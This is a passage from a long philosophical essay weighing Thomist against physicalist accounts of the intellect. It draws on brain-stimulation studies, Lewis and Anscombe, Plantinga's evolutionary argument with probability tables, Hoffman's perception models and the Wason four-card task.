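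Aquinas also says that the intellect keeps its concepts when it isn't using them. A patient who no longer knows what a violin is should therefore still have the concept but be unable to use it. Neurologists similarly distinguish storage disorders, in which the information is lost, from access disorders, in which it remains but the patient can't retrieve it. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* cites a study in which ten patients made consistent errors with both words and drawings, which suggests that the information was lost. It also cites a patient whose performance differed between naming drawings and understanding words, which suggests a problem with access.

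These cases can't decide between the Thomist and physicalist accounts. A Thomist can say that the patient has lost the brain's store of phantasms, or sensory images, but still has the concept in the intellect, with nothing to apply it to. Someone who has permanently lost the only way of using a concept would make the same mistakes on every test as someone who has lost the concept itself.

### Penfield's electrodes

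Another clinical argument draws on the effects of stimulating the brain during surgery. Wilder Penfield, who operated on people with epilepsy in Montreal in the last century, kept many of his patients awake and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find the areas he had to avoid. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the journalist Denyse O'Leary use his results in *The Immortal Mind* (2025) to argue for an immaterial soul. According to Catholic Insight's review of the book, they say that stimulation and seizures evoke movements, sensations, emotions and memories, but never reasoning or free will. On Mind Matters, Egnor gave calculus as an example of thinking that seizures never evoke.

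In *How a Neurosurgeon Showed That Abstract Thought Is Immaterial*, Egnor (2025) estimates that Penfield stimulated patients' brains about 1.1 million times, based on 1,100 operations of about eight hours each and roughly two stimulations a minute. Egnor says that none of these stimulations produced an abstract thought. The estimate is not based on a count from Penfield's records and is probably much too high, because Penfield would have had to stimulate the brain every 30 seconds throughout each operation, even while he was opening the skull.

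Even a much smaller number of failures would matter if nothing else could explain them. But one critic told Egnor that every mental task uses a network of brain areas, and that a single electrode could hardly activate a whole network. Egnor replied that Penfield did evoke complex memories in about 5% of cases, so electrodes can activate networks, and that none of these 55,000 stimulations produced abstract thought. The critic had spoken of "cases", and if those were patients rather than stimulations, 55,000 is wrong as well. Egnor still has a point, because if an electrode can make someone relive a scene, a physicalist should explain why it doesn't make them do a sum.

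Part of the explanation may be that a current crudely changes the activity of all the cells near the electrode. In the earlier two-cell example, the sum of the firing rates gave the picture and the difference gave the rule. If an electrode makes both cells fire three more times a second, the pattern for picture A becomes the pattern for picture B, but the difference is unchanged, so the rule stays the same. A surgeon with this electrode could change what the patient seemed to see but never the rule, although the same two cells carry both. Real brains are far more complicated, but the example shows that an electrode's failure to evoke something is weak evidence that the brain doesn't do it.

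Seizures are even cruder, because they make huge numbers of brain cells fire together. Nobody expects a seizure to make a sheepdog herd sheep, even though Thomists attribute herding entirely to the dog's bodily powers.

### Thoughts that electrodes have evoked

Egnor's claim also seems to be false as it stands. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) reported that stimulation at the front of the brain produced thoughts in three of 52 patients. One woman was listing words when the current came on. She stopped and said that "the idea of leaving" had replaced the word in her mind. One man had a thought that seemed to come from nowhere, and another felt as if someone had erased all his thoughts and put something else there.

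Seizures can also cause thoughts, a symptom neurologists call forced thinking. Popa and colleagues say that Penfield, the surgeon whom Egnor cites, and his colleague Herbert Jasper were the first to use the term. Penfield applied it to a rare symptom of seizures in the frontal lobes.

Raccah, Block and Fox review other cases in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* One patient said, "I had a thought about a game that kids play in the summer", but couldn't think which game it was. Another patient thought about a person but had no visual image and couldn't say what the person looked like. Thomists use examples like these to distinguish concepts from pictures. Raccah and colleagues advise caution, because there have been few such patients and the effects have varied. But they report that patients almost never describe an effect when the doctors only pretend to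 turn on the current, so imagination or politeness is unlikely to explain the reports.

Egnor could make the narrower claim that electrical stimulation doesn't produce reasoning. None of these patients worked out a sum or drew a conclusion because of the current, and someone might classify the idea of leaving as an urge and the summer game as a half-recovered memory. The claim may be true, but it covers only reasoning, not a whole class of mental content that electrodes can't reach. Reasoning takes several steps in the right order, and five seconds of current is unlikely to produce them.

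Penfield's failures are also a poor guide to what electrodes can do. Raccah and colleagues say that the only effect he ever reported from stimulating the prefrontal cortex, the large area at the front of the brain, was movement. Later researchers have evoked smells, tastes and sadness there, though at only 17% of the sites they tried on its underside. Since Penfield missed these effects, he could have missed thoughts too.

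In a study of 67 patients and 1,537 sites, stimulation had an effect about two thirds of the time in areas such as the visual cortex, and none at the very front of the brain. One of the researchers writes in *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* that the networks for the most abstract kinds of thinking were the least likely to respond. Both Egnor and a physicalist who thinks that abstract thought depends on fine patterns across many cells would expect this. Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead*, a reply to an earlier version of Egnor's argument, grants that stimulating single points mostly evokes sensations and movements, but denies that this is a good argument against materialism. Neuroscientists have mapped the unresponsive areas in some detail, though Mind Matters' *Why Egnor Finds Neuroscientists’ Lack of Curiosity “Unbelievable”* (2026)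 complains that they don't seem to want to know about such findings.

Hall (2016), in *How Neuroscience Points to Dualism*, quotes Egnor as saying that brain stimulation could only switch abstract thought off. Aquinas would have expected this effect, since stimulation could disturb the imagination. But stimulation can also change how people think without stopping them. In *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (2024), researchers stimulated parts of the brain that are active when the mind wanders while participants thought of new uses for ordinary objects. The participants' ideas became less original, but they produced as many as before.

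Egnor's argument doesn't even fit well with Aquinas's account. If thinking begins from phantasms and phantasms are in the brain, an electrode that produces a phantasm should often lead to a thought. Raccah and colleagues describe a patient who suddenly seemed to see "a church, a castle, a big room". That patient was applying general concepts to what the stimulation had made them see. Aquinas could say that the electrode produced the images and the intellect recognised what they were images of. He has no reason to predict that stimulation will never be followed by abstract thought, so such a case would not count against his account.

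### What could tell the accounts apart

On both accounts, brain damage should impair thinking, and stimulating the brain may sometimes lead to thought. A patient who still understood everything after losing all the relevant brain tissue would be a serious problem for physicalists, but Aquinas doesn't predict such a patient either. He expects understanding without a brain only after death, when neurologists can't test for it.

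Even if surgeons could give someone a new concept, such as that of a prime number, by producing precise patterns of brain activity, this would not help decide between the two accounts. Physicalists would count it as a success for their view, while Thomists could say that the stimulation had supplied a very good phantasm.

Evidence could favour one side only if Thomists said in advance what a phantasm can't represent. Suppose they said that no brain state can represent what apples and bananas have in common, apart from any particular fruit. Researchers could then look for a pattern in the temporal lobes that was the same for apples, bananas and the word "fruit", and test whether disrupting it made people lose the concept of fruit and little else. If it did, this version of the Thomist account would be hard to defend. If patients kept the pattern and could still picture fruit and say the word,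 but no longer understood what fruit was, physicalists would have to find the concept elsewhere in the brain or admit that they had been looking for the wrong kind of thing.

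## Plantinga's tiger and the reliability of an evolved brain

Even if a pattern in the temporal lobes carried the concept of fruit, it would not explain why people are so often right about fruit. On a physicalist account, physical events in the brain cause every belief, true or false, and natural selection shaped the brain by preserving creatures that behaved in useful ways. The writer C. S. Lewis and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who accepts this account loses their reason to trust their beliefs, including their belief in the account itself. Both were attacking naturalism, which Lewis defines as the doctrine that nothing exists except nature, and Plantinga as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. Plantinga adds that nearly all naturalists are physicalists about human beings.

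### Lewis and Anscombe

In *Miracles* (1947), Lewis compared two men who think that a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has feared black dogs since one bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. Both histories explain the man's belief, but the bite also gives us a reason to ignore it. Lewis concluded that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. He argued that if naturalism is true, mindless causes explain every thought, so every thought, including belief in naturalism, is as worthless as the frightened man's.

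Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, reprinted the reply to Lewis she read to Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She did not accept naturalism, but she thought Lewis's argument against it was bad because it confused irrational causes, such as prejudice, with merely non-rational ones, such as events in the body. We disbelieve a man with delirium tremens who sees snakes only because we already know that people in his condition see things that aren't there. A causal explanation counts against a belief only if we know that beliefs with that sort of cause are usually unreasonable.

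Anscombe also distinguished the causes of a belief from its grounds, the reasons that support it. Suppose a physiologist could explain every movement of someone's pen as they wrote out a proof. The explanation would not include validity, but it would not show that the proof was mistaken either. We would have to read the proof to find out whether its conclusion follows.

Lewis answered at the meeting that grounds must also be causes, because a belief is rational only if the person holds it as a result of recognising a ground for it. He developed this reply for the 1960 edition of *Miracles*. According to Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, he replaced the last ten of the chapter's sixteen paragraphs with 25 new ones. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, starts from two uses of "because". Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster, and he must be ill because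 he hasn't got up yet. The lobster caused his illness, and his staying in bed is our ground for believing he is ill. Lewis asked how the existence of good grounds could help to cause a belief. He answered that one thought can cause another by "being seen to be" a ground for it, and he thought naturalism leaves no room for this kind of seeing.

*Lewis on Naturalism*, a set of lecture notes, identifies the premise that a physicalist will want to deny, namely that if naturalism is true, whether people have rational grounds makes no difference to what they conclude. Suppose a woman believes that either Ann or Ben ate the cake, learns that Ben was away, and concludes that it was Ann. A physicalist can say that these beliefs are brain states, and that her brain is organised so that two beliefs related in this way lead to the third. If she had learned that Ann was away, she would have blamed Ben,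 so her grounds do affect her conclusion. Lewis would say that this is still not seeing that the conclusion follows, and Ross would say that no brain state has a definite enough form. But Lewis gave no separate argument that a brain can't be sensitive to grounds.

Some of Lewis's friends described the 1948 meeting as a horrible experience for him, though Anscombe remembered a sober discussion. In 1981 she wrote that her criticisms had been fair but that she had not recognised the depth of the problem. She thought that the new chapter was much better, and that nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected to its actual occurrence. She was right about the 1947 argument, and Lewis's 1960 question is still a good one. The example of the cake suggests how a physicalist might begin to answer it.

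Anscombe's reply also leaves room for a different argument, because she allowed that a causal explanation discredits a belief if beliefs with that sort of cause are usually unreasonable. Plantinga makes a claim of this kind about all beliefs that come from unguided evolution. DePoe, in *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, warns against treating Plantinga's argument as a new version of Lewis's, because the two have different standards for rational thought. Lewis required insight into why a conclusion follows, while Plantinga asks how many of our beliefs are true. DePoe prefers Lewis's argument because of this difference.

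### Paul and the tiger

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga calls a faculty such as memory or perception reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. His argument concerns the probability that our faculties are reliable (R) if naturalism is true (N) and we evolved as current theory describes (E). He writes this probability as P(R/N&E).

He thinks this probability is low because natural selection acts on behaviour, and on beliefs only through behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who says that nervous systems exist to get the body to the right place for feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that truth "takes the hindmost". To avoid bias in our own favour, he asks us to imagine creatures like us on another planet. There are four possibilities:

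- Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour.
- Their beliefs cause their behaviour, but not because of their content.
- Their beliefs cause their behaviour because of their content, but make them less likely to survive and reproduce.
- Their beliefs cause their behaviour because of their content, and help them survive and reproduce.

If a creature's beliefs had no effect on its behaviour, natural selection could not favour true ones. The same seems to follow if beliefs affected behaviour but their content did not. In the same way, a dictionary that falls on your foot hurts because it is heavy, whether or not its definitions are correct.

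The last possibility is the common-sense one, which Plantinga discusses with a story about Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a hungry tiger. Paul needs to run to survive, but a false belief could make him do so. Perhaps he would love to be eaten, but thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for a better one. Perhaps he thinks the tiger is a big friendly cat and wants to pet it, but believes that people pet cats by running away from them. Or perhaps he thinks it is an illusion, and has resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it to keep his weight down.

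To get P(R/N&E), we multiply the probability of each possibility by the probability of reliability if it holds, and add up the results. Someone who assigns 0.9 to the common-sense possibility, and 0.9 to reliability if it holds, will get at least 0.81. The result therefore depends mainly on how likely it is that content affects behaviour, and on whether Paul is a realistic example.

Suppose the probability really is low. Plantinga thinks that naturalists are then like someone who buys bathroom scales and learns that nearly all the scales from that factory show random weights. They have a reason to stop trusting the scales, and weighing themselves again won't help. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines the argument roughly as follows:

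1. Given N and E, the probability that one's own faculties are reliable is low, or else inscrutable, meaning that one can't tell what it is.
2. So anyone who accepts N and E has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable.
3. Nothing defeats this defeater.
4. So they have a defeater for all their other beliefs, including naturalism.

If the argument works, naturalism might still be true, but nobody could rationally believe it together with evolution.

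### The odds for a thousand beliefs

A simple calculation can make P(R/N&E) look tiny. Suppose Paul has 1,000 beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, and the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. Suppose also that he counts as reliable if at least 750 are true. The probability that he is reliable is the number of ways to choose 750 or more of the 1,000 beliefs, divided by 2^1000, the number of possible combinations of true and false beliefs. That is about 7 × 10^−59, or roughly the chance of tossing 193 heads in a row.

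But real beliefs are not independent of one another. If Paul's eyesight is good, most of what he believes by looking will be true, and if it is bad, much will be false. Suppose, to exaggerate, that his beliefs fall into groups of equal size, and that each group has an even chance of being all true or all false.

| How the 1,000 beliefs are grouped | Chance that at least 750 are true |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate beliefs | 7 × 10^−59 |
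| 100 groups of 10 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 10 groups of 100 | 5.5% |
| 4 groups of 250 | 31% |
| 1 group of 1,000 | 50% |

Shared causes do not make Paul right more often on average. With ten groups, he also has a 5.5% chance that at most a quarter of his beliefs are true. But shared causes make extreme results much more common, so a population of creatures with various senses and habits of thought would include some that were mostly right. If those creatures lived longer, natural selection could favor their senses and habits of thought.

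The result depends just as much on the assumption that each belief has an even chance of being true. If true beliefs guide action better, selection may have raised that chance. For 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least 750 are true is about 1 in 4,000 if each has a 70% chance of being true, and more than 99.9% if each has an 80% chance. Because the result is so sensitive to what we assume about a single belief, we can't use the tiny figure at the top of the table as evidence about evolution unless we already have a reason to think that an evolved belief is no more likely to be true than false.

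### How useful false beliefs are

Paul's story gives little reason to think so. His false belief saves him only because he happens to have a strange desire, or a second false belief, that cancels it out. But he will also use the belief in other situations. If he thinks tigers are friendly, he may leave his baby beside one, and if he thinks running away is how to pet an animal, he will never get near his dog. He would need a new lucky error each time. The true belief that tigers eat people is useful to him whether he wants to protect his children, dig a pit or get rid of an enemy.

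Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga considers every mind we can imagine, whereas natural selection can act only on variants that occur. Zebras with machine guns would be safer from lions, but no ancestral zebra had one. Even if Paul's odd combinations of belief and desire would have worked as well as ours, we have no reason to think any of our ancestors had them.

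They also explain why Churchland's remark about truth does not help Plantinga. Once we know that a storm is coming, a barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast, but barometers are still a good guide to rain. Likewise, once we know how a belief makes an animal behave, the truth of the belief may make no further difference to the animal's survival. True beliefs could still evolve more often, because they produce useful behaviour more often.

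Plantinga has a better example than Paul, which Fitelson and Sober take from one of his unpublished papers. Imagine creatures who believe of every tree that it is a witch-tree. These beliefs are all false, but the creatures climb trees and gather fruit as we do. They make the same error about every tree, so they don't need new luck each time for a false belief to lead to useful action. They are still right about where the trees are, which ones bear fruit and which will take their weight. The false part of their belief makes no difference to what they do, so natural selection would not remove it. The example suggests that evolved creatures will tend to be right about how things behave but may be wrong about what things ultimately are.

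Some false beliefs might be useful in themselves. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) cites Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and is safer as a result. The commenter also cites Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which errors in human vision help us tell things apart, and Chris Stephens's work on situations in which it is better to be safe than sorry.

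Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a tiger. Running away uses one unit of energy, and staying put when there is a tiger does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. An animal that always runs loses one unit per rustle, compared with an average of 50 for an animal that never runs. If an animal could run only by believing "tiger", natural selection would favour a belief that is false nineteen times out of twenty. But an animal that believes "that could be a tiger" will also run, and its belief will be true every time. Caution therefore leads to false beliefs mainly in animals that can't represent degrees of risk.

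### Whether content explains behaviour

These replies assume that the content of a belief affects what an animal does. Plantinga doubts that a physicalist can explain how it could. He says that a belief in the brain would have content as well as physical properties, such as the number and connections of its nerve cells. The physical properties would explain how the belief moves the muscles, so its content would seem to have no effect on what the animal does.

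Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, replies that natural selection can favour true beliefs even if content has no effect on behaviour, as long as content and behaviour are conceptually linked. Suppose that a brain state sends an animal to the river when it is thirsty and away from the river when it wants to stay dry. This behaviour is already a reason to say that the state represents water at the river rather than a dry river bed. If animals with this state survive because they find water, natural selection favours a state with true content. Plantinga would need to show that no such links exist.

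Plantinga could answer that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, so Paul's running fits the belief that the tiger is a friendly cat, if he wants to pet it, as well as the belief that it is dangerous. That is true of a single run, but Paul's behaviour over a lifetime is harder to explain this way, because he walks up to his dog when he wants to pet it and warns his children about tigers. Millikan's theory links belief and behaviour even more closely, because a state that evolved by getting people away from predators means something like "predator here". But her theory requires such states to be right only often enough to be useful, so it doesn't guarantee that the great majority of beliefs are true.

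Fitelson and Sober add that beliefs and behaviour could be correlated even if neither caused the other. In some populations, resistance to malaria often occurs with anaemia because the same gene causes both. Belief and behaviour might similarly have a common cause in the brain, and without knowing more about that cause we can't say how likely it is that an evolved brain would be reliable. They say Plantinga came to accept this, and now regards the probability in this case as inscrutable.

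### From a low probability to a defeater

Plantinga's book *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) also contains a simpler argument, which he called preliminary. It uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(N&E/R) = P(R/N&E) × P(N&E) / P(R)

Plantinga argued that P(R) is close to 1, since we are nearly certain that our faculties are reliable. If P(R/N&E) is low, then so is P(N&E/R), and the reliability of our faculties is evidence against naturalism. Fitelson and Sober found that this contradicts Plantinga's other assumptions. He had treated naturalism and traditional theism as the only serious options and had given them comparable probabilities before considering R. If each has a probability of 0.5, and reliability has a probability of 0.1 on naturalism and 1 on theism, then P(R) is 0.55, which is not close to 1. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003),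 Plantinga admitted that he had confused the probability of R by itself with its probability given everything else we know, but said that the main argument was unaffected.

The main argument infers a defeater from a low probability, and Fitelson and Sober doubt that this inference works. If you draw the seven of diamonds from an ordinary pack, you have no reason to doubt that you drew it, although the chance was only 1 in 52. Similarly, a naturalist may have reasons for believing R that do not come from the theory of evolution, though Plantinga assumes that she has none. Fitelson and Sober also deny that an inscrutable probability is a defeater. Nobody knows the probability of special relativity given that birds fly, but that gives people who believe that birds fly no reason to doubt special relativity.

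They also object to treating reliability as a single claim, because people are more reliable on some subjects than others. If 500 claims about our reliability on particular subjects were independent and each had a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them were true would be below 1%, so a good theory can give a low probability to a long list of truths. And a reason to doubt that 90% of someone's beliefs are true isn't necessarily a reason to doubt that half of them are.

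Plantinga can reply that any further reasons for believing R would come from the faculties in question, just as a second reading would come from the same scales. This is a strong reply, but it applies to theists too, because nobody can justify all their faculties without using any of them. Fitelson and Sober point out that theists need their reasoning powers to conclude that God made those powers trustworthy. So the argument can work only if naturalism gives us a special reason for doubt, which requires the low probability that Paul's story does not establish.

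It is also unclear whether theism predicts human abilities better. Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and Fitelson and Sober ask why a perfect creator would have allowed this. The forum post *Probabilistic self-defeat arguments* suggests that a similar argument might defeat belief in a creator if we include possible creators who would give people false beliefs. In *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, Marques Segundo (2023) also criticises Plantinga's suggestion that guided evolution is the better theory.

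Even if Plantinga's argument succeeded, it would not show that the intellect is immaterial, because God could have given people reliable brains. Peter van Inwagen, whom Plantinga quotes on the naturalist's creed, believes in God and thinks human beings are wholly physical. An immaterial intellect would also be no more trustworthy than a brain if nobody had designed either to find the truth.

### Models in which fitness beats truth

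The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has tried to show that natural selection works against true perception. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that how much a thing benefits an animal depends on the animal, its state and what it is doing, as well as on the thing itself. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark) reports computer models in which perceptions tuned to these benefits can drive true perceptions to extinction.

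For example, suppose an animal lives among equal numbers of cold, cool, warm and hot pools. It finds food in the cool and warm pools, and its eggs survive in the warm and hot ones.

| Pool | Food | Eggs survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | no | no |
| Cool | yes | no |
| Warm | yes | yes |
| Hot | no | yes |

Suppose an animal's senses can produce only two signals. One kind of animal has one signal for the colder half of the temperature scale and another for the hotter half. Half the pools in each group contain food, so the signals don't help it eat. Another kind has one signal for the cool and warm pools, which contain food, and another for the cold and hot pools, which don't. When choosing between two randomly selected pools, the second kind gets food three times out of four and the first only half the time, so the first kind will die out.

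*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* assumes that perceiving means inferring the state of the world, and compares two ways of acting on a perception. An animal that follows the "truth" strategy acts on the most probable state of the world. An animal that follows the "fitness" strategy picks the action with the best average result. The paper gives a general proof that the fitness strategy does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

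The result is correct but less surprising than it sounds. When the grass rustles, the truth strategist concludes that there is no tiger, since that is nineteen times more likely, and stays where it is, while the fitness strategist runs. But the truth strategist fails because it ignores a relevant truth, the one-in-twenty chance of a tiger. An animal that took this into account would run too. Calling the winning perceptions false is also misleading. The signal for the cool and warm pools accurately indicates food, just as the frog's state means "frog food" on Millikan's account.

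The winning strategy also depends on how many things the animal needs to do. The two signals that help it find food don't help it choose where to lay eggs, since eggs are safe in half the pools with food and half the pools without it. An animal that uses the same senses for both tasks needs four signals, for food alone, eggs alone, both and neither. These correspond exactly to cool, hot, warm and cold. The animal can now tell all four temperatures apart, even though natural selection has rewarded it only for eating and breeding.

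Later evolutionary simulations produced this opposite result on a larger scale. When creatures had many independent goals and could not change their perception to suit each one, the fittest came to represent the world as it is. This seems closer to the human situation, since a stone can be a tool, a weapon, a seat or an obstacle, and it doesn't look different each time we change how we plan to use it.

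Hoffman draws a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, that space, time and shape are not even the right terms for describing objective reality. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) extends the question to the symmetries and geometries that we seem to find in the world. But the theorem alone does not support Hoffman's conclusion, because an animal could do better by tracking benefits whether or not the world contains space and time. Hoffman also has a problem like the one Plantinga finds in naturalism. The evidence for natural selection includes fossils, which we find in particular places and date to particular times. If we learn nothing about reality from our perceptions of place and time, it is hard to see why we should trust this evidence. Hoffman could answer that the theorem is mathematics and doesn't depend on fossils, but he would then need a reason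 to trust evolved creatures about mathematics.

### From tigers to theorems

Plantinga concedes that if useful behaviour makes reliable faculties likely, most of our beliefs relevant to survival are probably true. He denies that this extends to philosophy or abstract mathematics because, as he rightly points out, our ancestors did not need to prove Gödel's theorems to survive.

But a faculty can be useful beyond the tasks it evolved for. Fitelson and Sober say it is possible, though not certain, that modus ponens works both for avoiding tigers and for quantum physics. A hunter who reasons "if the tracks are fresh, the tiger is near; they are fresh; so it is near" uses the same form as a mathematician. A long proof is largely a series of such steps, so abstract mathematics doesn't need a separate faculty for each subject. However, the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the proof.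 Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will get through a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

People reduce this danger by checking. If three readers each miss one mistake in ten, independently of one another, only one mistake in a thousand will escape all three. A computer program can check every step of a proof without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Instruments can check the senses, as when a ruler shows that two lines are equal although one looks longer. Natural selection only had to make people good enough to build rulers and argue with each other. But checking works only against errors that the checkers do not share, so three readers with the same blind spot will all miss the same mistakes.

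Lewis would object that we use reasoning to conclude that checking makes us reliable. In 1960 he rejected the inference from "useful" to "true" because inference was what the naturalist had to defend. This would be a good objection to someone who hoped to prove from scratch that reasoning works. But a physicalist needs only to show that people who already trust their reasoning, as Lewis did, can accept evolution without gaining a new reason to doubt their reasoning, and in simple mathematics they can.

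Metaphysics is a harder case. The creatures who believed in witch-trees could live well without discovering their mistake, and no instrument would reveal it. Philosophers can catch a step that doesn't follow in each other's arguments, but they have no agreed way to test the starting points. Lewis imagined a naturalist who accepts this, gives up metaphysics and keeps only the reasoning needed to build bridges. He replied that the naturalist must then give up naturalism too, because the claim that nothing exists except nature goes far beyond what bridge-builders need to know.

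This argument is better than Plantinga's general one because it doesn't require doubts about tigers or arithmetic. It doesn't cast doubt on evolution, which biologists can check against fossils and genes, but it gives naturalists a reason to be less confident that there is nothing beyond nature. The same argument should make Thomists less confident about their own metaphysics, since nobody can check with an instrument whether a human soul exists in its own right.

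## The four-card test and the Thomist account of truth and error

In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason described a four-card puzzle about letters and numbers that most people get wrong. People do much better on a puzzle of the same form about who may drink beer. A Thomist has to explain why an immaterial intellect fails so often at the first version, and a physicalist has to explain why a brain that can solve the second often can't solve the first.

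### Vowels and even numbers

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. The two cards showing letters have numbers on the back, and the two showing numbers have letters. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The puzzle is to choose the cards you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break it.

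| Card | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, if there is an odd number on the back |
| K | No, because the rule doesn't cover consonants |
| 4 | No, because an even number may go with any letter |
| 7 | Yes, if there is a vowel on the back |

The answer is therefore A and 7. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the 128 students Wason first tested chose this pair, while 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. If the students had tossed a coin for each card, about eight would have been right.

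A and 4 is the wrong answer even for students who may have thought that the rule also worked in reverse, so that every card with an even number had to have a vowel. On that reading, a K with an even number on the back would also break the rule, so they should have turned over all four cards. Wason explained to some people, with examples, that they should not assume the reverse, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that very few of them then got the puzzle completely right.

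### Beer and cassava root

In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers in a bar where, by law, anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Each of four cards stood for one customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides showed beer, cola, 22 and 16. An officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to A and 7. The magazine Nautilus reports that about 75% of people chose correctly.

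*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined the results of 228 experiments. The table gives the percentage of people who made each of the four most common choices. It uses the names of Wason's cards for the matching cards in other versions.

| Kind of rule | A | A and 4 | A, 4 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
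| Everyday facts, such as how people travel | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| What people may or must do | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These figures leave out everyone who made a rarer choice, so they somewhat overstate how often people choose correctly. In one experiment with letters and numbers, 20 of 351 people chose the right pair, which is 6% of the whole group but 9% of those who made one of the four common choices.

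Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, gave the same people different versions of the four-card test. In each of her first two experiments, 24 Harvard students solved four puzzles, two of them about invented cultures. One rule was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit that men earned by getting the tattoo. In another, men with tattoos lived in a different place and ate the food available there. When the rule was about earning a benefit, 75% of the students in the first experiment chose correctly. Students did much worse when an unfamiliar rule only described what people did, with 25% getting that version right in the second experiment.

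So the difference isn't just that some people reason well and others badly. *Reasoning in the Wason 4-Card Selection Task*, a university handout, says that people who have just solved a realistic version generally do no better on the version with letters and numbers, and that most of them don't notice that the two puzzles have the same form. However, Cosmides cites an experiment by Cox and Griggs in which the first puzzle helped with the second.

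### How the agent intellect forms a concept

Aquinas thinks we don't go wrong in forming concepts, so he would not look for the students' mistake in their concepts of a vowel or an even number. The agent intellect abstracts a nature from a phantasm, or sensory image, and a second power, the possible intellect, receives this nature and so has a concept.

Pasnau describes abstraction as selective attention. The agent intellect attends to one aspect of what the image presents and leaves out the rest. How much it leaves out depends on the subject. A biologist thinking about human beings leaves out this flesh and these bones, but not flesh and bones in general. A geometer thinking about curves also leaves out colour, heat and hardness, and keeps only the idea of something extended. Someone thinking about existence or unity leaves out matter altogether.

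Aquinas doesn't explain how the agent intellect picks out the right aspect. Pasnau says Aquinas treats this as a basic ability that nobody can analyse further. The philosopher Peter Geach thought that no one could acquire concepts by attending to one feature and ignoring others, and concluded that Aquinas can't have believed that people do. Pasnau replies that Aquinas did believe this but expected less of abstraction than Geach supposed. On Pasnau's reading, abstraction at first produces only very general concepts, such as that of a being. A person gets from there to the concept of a dog by reasoning, practice and repeated attention to images.

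Pasnau also quotes Aquinas as saying that the senses must in some way apprehend the universal nature in a particular thing, since otherwise they could not give rise to universal knowledge. This is a large concession, because it means that a bodily power already takes in what the intellect needs to know about dogs, and the intellect only has to separate it from everything else.

### Where error enters

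For Aquinas, truth is a match between the intellect and the thing it understands. *Thomas Aquinas on whether the Intellect Can Be False*, a translation of question 17, article 3 of the *Summa Theologiae*, begins with two reasons for thinking that the intellect is never wrong. Augustine said that anyone who is deceived about something does not understand it, and Aristotle said that the intellect is always right.

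Aquinas accepts this for simple concepts. He compares the intellect with sight, which receives a likeness of colour and is not deceived about colour unless something is wrong with the eye. The intellect likewise receives a likeness of what a thing is, and is not deceived about that. Someone who merely thinks of a stone hasn't claimed anything that could be false. Error enters when the intellect "combines", by affirming one thing of another, or "divides", by denying it, as when a person who knows what a stone is judges that stones feel pain.

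In question 85, article 6, Aquinas adds that people can go wrong in reasoning from one judgement to another. But he thinks they cannot be wrong about first principles, such as that a whole is greater than its part, because anyone who understands the words sees that they are true. He allows two indirect ways of being wrong about what a thing is, both of which involve combining concepts. Someone may apply the definition of one thing to another, such as that of a circle to a man, or may put together a definition whose parts conflict, such as "a four-footed animal that reasons".

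This doctrine is weaker than it seems. Aquinas also says repeatedly that the essences of things are unknown to us. The two claims are consistent if he means that a person either grasps what a thing is or fails to, and can't grasp it wrongly. But that wouldn't make anyone good at grasping what things are. People who thought that whales were fish had either combined concepts badly or never grasped what a whale is, and they couldn't tell by introspection that anything was wrong.

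Augustine's remark that nobody can be deceived about what they understand similarly implies that nearly all of Wason's students failed to understand a short sentence about vowels and even numbers. More plausibly, they understood the sentence but didn't work out what would make it false.

### The part played by God

Some Islamic philosophers, including Avicenna, believed that a single agent intellect, separate from all human beings, supplies everyone's concepts. Aquinas answered that each person has their own agent intellect. He described it as a light by which people make things intelligible, and held that it is a created likeness of God's light. On his account, a geometer needs no special revelation to understand triangles, because God gave her the power to understand them herself.

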